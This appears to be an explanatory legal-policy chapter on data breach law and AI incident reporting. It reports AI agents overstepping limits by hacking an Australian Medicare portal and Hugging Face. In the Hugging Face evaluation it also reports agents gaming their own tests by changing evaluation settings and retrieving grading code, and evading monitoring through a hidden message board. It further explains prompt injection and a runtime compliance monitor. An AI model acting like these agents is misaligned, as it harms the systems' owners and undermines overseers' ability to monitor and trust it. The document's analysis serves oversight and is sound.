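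The Danish authority had also examined the municipality of Kerteminde, which had limited its computers to one AI tool and told staff not to enter personal data in it. The authority reminded the municipality that such bans are generally insufficient, but closed the case without further action.

The Danish guidance mentions logging only as an example, so logging is not strictly compulsory. But an organisation that has already had such a breach would struggle to justify having no technical control. The same log could also reveal an employee who asks for malware. An employer that wants to use the log this way should tell staff in advance.

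### Breach notice within 72 hours

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or lets someone see data they should not. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk is high, the controller must normally also tell the people affected.

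A data breach can happen without an attacker. If a hospital's AI agent emails one patient's file to another patient, the hospital must assess the breach, and an AI company that runs the agent as the hospital's processor must tell the hospital as soon as it finds out.

Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a controller becomes aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before reaching that point, and its first report to the authority can be incomplete. The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

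The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have extended the deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and required companies to report only high-risk ones. That would have spared companies a lot of paperwork, but regulators would have learned less from minor incidents. The Danish authority noticed from repeated breach reports that organisations' internal rules were failing.

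### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the breach, missing information for users, the lack of a lawful basis for training, inaccurate answers about people and the absence of age checks.

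The Garante used its power under Article 58 to limit or ban processing. As with DeepSeek later, it could act alone, because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. In April the Garante set its terms for lifting the order:

- OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users before they signed up.
- It had to base training on consent or legitimate interests instead of its contract with users.
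- It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT.
- It had to let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was technically impossible.
- It had to ask users' ages as soon as the service returned, and introduce a proper age-check system by 30 September.
- It had to run a public information campaign.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The order had worked quickly, and OpenAI made changes that it could offer in other countries too. But apart from the age checks, the terms did nothing to prevent harmful uses of the model. Almost every chatbot processes personal data, so a data protection authority can shut down almost any of them for a data protection violation, but it could not ban one merely for helping users write malware.

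National orders are also easy to evade. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also rose. This suggests that many users soon regained access to ChatGPT or found a substitute, as a determined attacker would have done.

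### Grok and the Irish regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, and in September it made the commitment permanent for those it had collected between May and August.

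The regulator has since opened two formal inquiries. The first, opened in April 2025, concerns the use of public posts to train Grok. The second began in February 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. It covers, among other things, whether X carried out the impact assessment that Article 35 requires. This inquiry is the closest of these cases to ordinary AI safety work, because it concerns harmful output that better safeguards could have blocked. The GDPR applies because the images depict identifiable people, so the regulator would have had no comparable case if Grok had given users instructions for making a weapon.

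Opening an inquiry does not stop the processing. The same regulator took from September 2021 to May 2025 to decide its case on TikTok's data transfers to China, so a company can release several generations of models before an inquiry ends.

Supervision before launch can be faster. In its September 2026 report, the Data Protection Commission describes its voluntary scheme as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets it influence products before they process anyone's data. The Commission recorded a significant increase in AI cases between 2021 and 2025, partly because of generative AI. Its observations on the technology cover transparency, lawful basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none of these headings concerns dangerous uses of a model.

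Users can now connect AI agents to their email and direct messages. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools read. After talks with the regulator, they have committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that breaches the GDPR, partly because the people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists. It also secured commitments from several companies not to train on sensitive data, and is still negotiating on this and other issues.

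The statement makes no exception for safety training. This could hinder work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email so that the recipient's agent will follow them. Real malicious emails are the best examples for training a detector, and they arrive in private inboxes. A company can argue that an attacker's message deserves little protection, but it has to read ordinary messages to find the malicious ones. Training on invented attacks, or on emails that users choose to report, would be safer. The statement concerns training, so it does not prevent an agent from checking a message for hidden instructions before acting on it.

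### Belgium's order to a chatbot app

On 17 November 2026 Belgium's Autorité de protection des données published a decision about an unnamed app for creating personalised chatbots. In *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the authority accepts that the company has a legitimate interest in training on ordinary conversations, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had put several safeguards in place. But the company needed explicit consent to use data that reveal someone's health, sexual orientation or religion, and did not have it. It had also told users too little about how it used such data.

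The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply. If it misses that deadline, it must pay 1,000 euros a day for each of the two violations. The parties had 30 days to appeal. Unlike the Italian order, this one lets the service continue while the company fixes the problem. The combined penalty of 2,000 euros a day may persuade a small company to comply, but it would have little effect on OpenAI or Google.

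The decision makes it riskier for safety teams to train a misuse classifier on users' conversations. Although preventing a biological attack is a more important purpose than the app's purpose of improving its answers, a legitimate purpose was not enough for the sensitive data in the Belgian case. Asking people suspected of misuse for explicit consent is unlikely to work.

### The Medicare portal

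The GDPR and similar laws assume that an organisation will notice when someone has broken into its systems. That assumption failed in an incident in Australia, where only the intruder's operator knew about the break-in.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

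OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, so Australia's government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI had documented it. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

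#### Who had to notify whom?

Privacy law apparently did not require anyone to be notified when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department portal. Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme requires an organisation to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the portal held aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI's own review also found no evidence of such access.

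Even if the agent had copied patients' records, the main duty would have fallen on Services Australia, because it held them. But the agency could not report a breach it did not know about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

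The GDPR would have produced much the same result. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach binds the controller of the data, and a processor must warn the controller it works for. An intruder is neither the controller nor the processor of its victim's data. If OpenAI had kept a copy of European patients' records, it would probably have become a controller of that copy and had to inform the patients under Article 14. But that duty allows up to a month and has exceptions, so it is a poor substitute for a prompt warning.

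In *Comment*, Hall (2026), a data protection specialist at a law firm, argues that a similar breach might not have been reportable in the UK because the data were not sensitive and OpenAI had contained the incident. A simpler reason is that the incident involved no personal data. Hall would prefer a fixed threshold like the one in HIPAA, which requires organisations to notify the government and the media within 60 days if a breach affects more than 500 people. But HIPAA also leaves some discretion, since an organisation need not report if it can show a low probability that someone compromised the data. This incident would not have met the threshold anyway, because it affected no patients.

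#### The privacy regulator and the new Australian rules

The Australian government treated the incident as a cybersecurity and AI policy matter. The prime minister's department led a rapid review with the cybersecurity, AI and signals intelligence bodies and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, was not among them.

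A year before, the regulator had suggested extending its breach scheme to AI, with a register of adverse AI incidents and a single portal for reporting them (OAIC, 2025). But the register would have covered only AI that the government deploys, so it would not have applied to an American company's agent that attacked a government website.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that AI companies will have to report hacks. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament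 they would welcome mandatory reporting.

The new law should allow incomplete reports, as the GDPR does. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

The incident also affects how long companies should keep logs. OpenAI documented the breach 54 days after it happened, and might never have found it if the company had deleted its records of agent runs after 30 days. By October OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Records of internal tests usually contain much less personal data than customers' conversations, so a company can justify keeping them for longer.

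### The Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Unlike the Medicare portal, Hugging Face has user accounts. If the agents reached the names, email addresses or access keys of people in the EU, Hugging Face would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put those people at risk. In the United States, state breach laws would apply if the agents obtained certain kinds of data, such as a username with its password. OpenAI would have to give notice as a controller only if the incident compromised data it was itself responsible for.

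According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An AI safety researcher may find this more worrying than a leak of email addresses, because the agents interfered with the tests meant to measure their behaviour. If the computers held no personal data, breach law would not apply, even though OpenAI was the victim and knew what had happened.

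*The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the training text that derives safety duties from the GDPR, distinguishes security from safety by whether there is an attacker. Rogue agents do not fit this distinction well, because the incident was an outside attack for Hugging Face and a failure of its own system for OpenAI.

### Breach law and AI incident laws compared

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents whether or not they involve personal data. The EU's AI Act does the same for the most capable general-purpose models. These laws also have gaps, because most of their reporting triggers depend on severe harm.

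| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware | The data protection authority |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority if the danger is imminent |
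| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, with a definition that largely follows California's | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

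The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered any of them. It injured nobody, did little damage and, as far as anyone has reported, did not involve the agent deceiving OpenAI. The AI Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers an internal agent. The Hugging Face incident is more likely to qualify under SB 53, because agents that use a hidden message board may be deceiving their developer to escape its monitoring. SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to test hacking skills.

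The laws also differ in the other failures they miss:

| Failure | GDPR breach notice | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent publishes 5,000 patients' records | Yes | No, unless it leads to much greater harm | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights law |
| An agent hacks a server that holds no personal data | No | Only if severe harm or dangerous deception is involved | Only if serious harm follows |
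| Agents deceive their developer to avoid monitoring | No | Yes, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Only if serious harm follows |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Only if the weights contain personal data | Only if someone dies or is injured | Probably, within 5 days under the Code |
| A model helps plan an attack that police prevent | No | Probably not | Probably not |

A shorter deadline would not close these gaps. A report to a state office also might not reach the organisation an agent has hacked, since none of these AI laws clearly requires the developer to warn the victim. The GDPR's rule for processors is a better model. A similar rule could require anyone who operates an agent to tell a system's owner as soon as they find that the agent entered the system without permission, whatever data the system held. If that duty had applied with a 72-hour deadline from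 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did.

### A monitor that checks agents while they work

A report comes after the damage, whereas a runtime monitor can block an agent's action before it happens. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present a monitor called C-Trace that checks an agent against four GDPR rules. It sits between the agent and its tools, such as a customer database or an email service. It works as follows:

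1. The monitor records each message, tool call, consent and deletion request as an event. It labels the event with the types of personal data involved and the purposes they serve.
2. It checks the event, and everything that happened earlier in the conversation, against the rules. The agent may use data for a purpose that needs consent only if the person has consented. Every purpose must be on a list that the company declared in advance. A tool call may contain only data that one of its purposes requires. After someone has asked for deletion, the agent may not disclose that person's data again.
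3. The monitor allows the action, removes the unnecessary data or blocks the action. It writes the result to an audit log.

Suppose a customer types that they agreed yesterday to receive marketing emails. The agent may treat this as true and try to send one. The monitor blocks the email unless the company's own system has recorded the consent.

The researchers tested C-Trace on agents for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, with 400 attack conversations for each. They used GPT-4o-mini and set it to obey every request, so that the results would measure the monitor and not the model's refusals. A standard tool that checks single messages for personal data let through nearly all the violations of the consent rule, because it kept no record of earlier events.

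| Errors in the monitor's data labels | Violations missed, worst case | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The researchers measured the two kinds of error separately, by removing correct labels and by adding wrong ones. The perfect score in the first row mainly shows that the rules work as written, and Kahani and colleagues say it does not guarantee the same result in real use. With 10% label errors, a shop handling 10,000 ordinary conversations a day could wrongly interrupt up to 1,600 of them. What counts as a violation is also partly a matter of judgement. A separate AI judge's verdicts, based only on the text of the GDPR, matched the researchers' test in 88% of cases overall but only 71% for consent.

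C-Trace can protect both privacy and safety, because an agent that cannot collect or disclose unnecessary data also does less damage when someone manipulates it. Checking an event typically takes about two millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave C-Trace out. Its audit log would help a company find out what data an agent took, which the company needs to know for a breach notice. The log would also contain personal data, so the company would have to secure it and set a deletion date.

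However, the four rules would probably not have stopped the Medicare agent, because it was acting for its assigned purpose and the statistics it took were not personal data. A company could add a rule that blocks an agent from running commands on servers it has no permission to use. Recognising such an attempt is harder than checking a list of purposes, because a hacking command can look like an ordinary web request. But even a rule that caught only some attempts could have alerted OpenAI on 19 June, weeks before it found the breach in old records.
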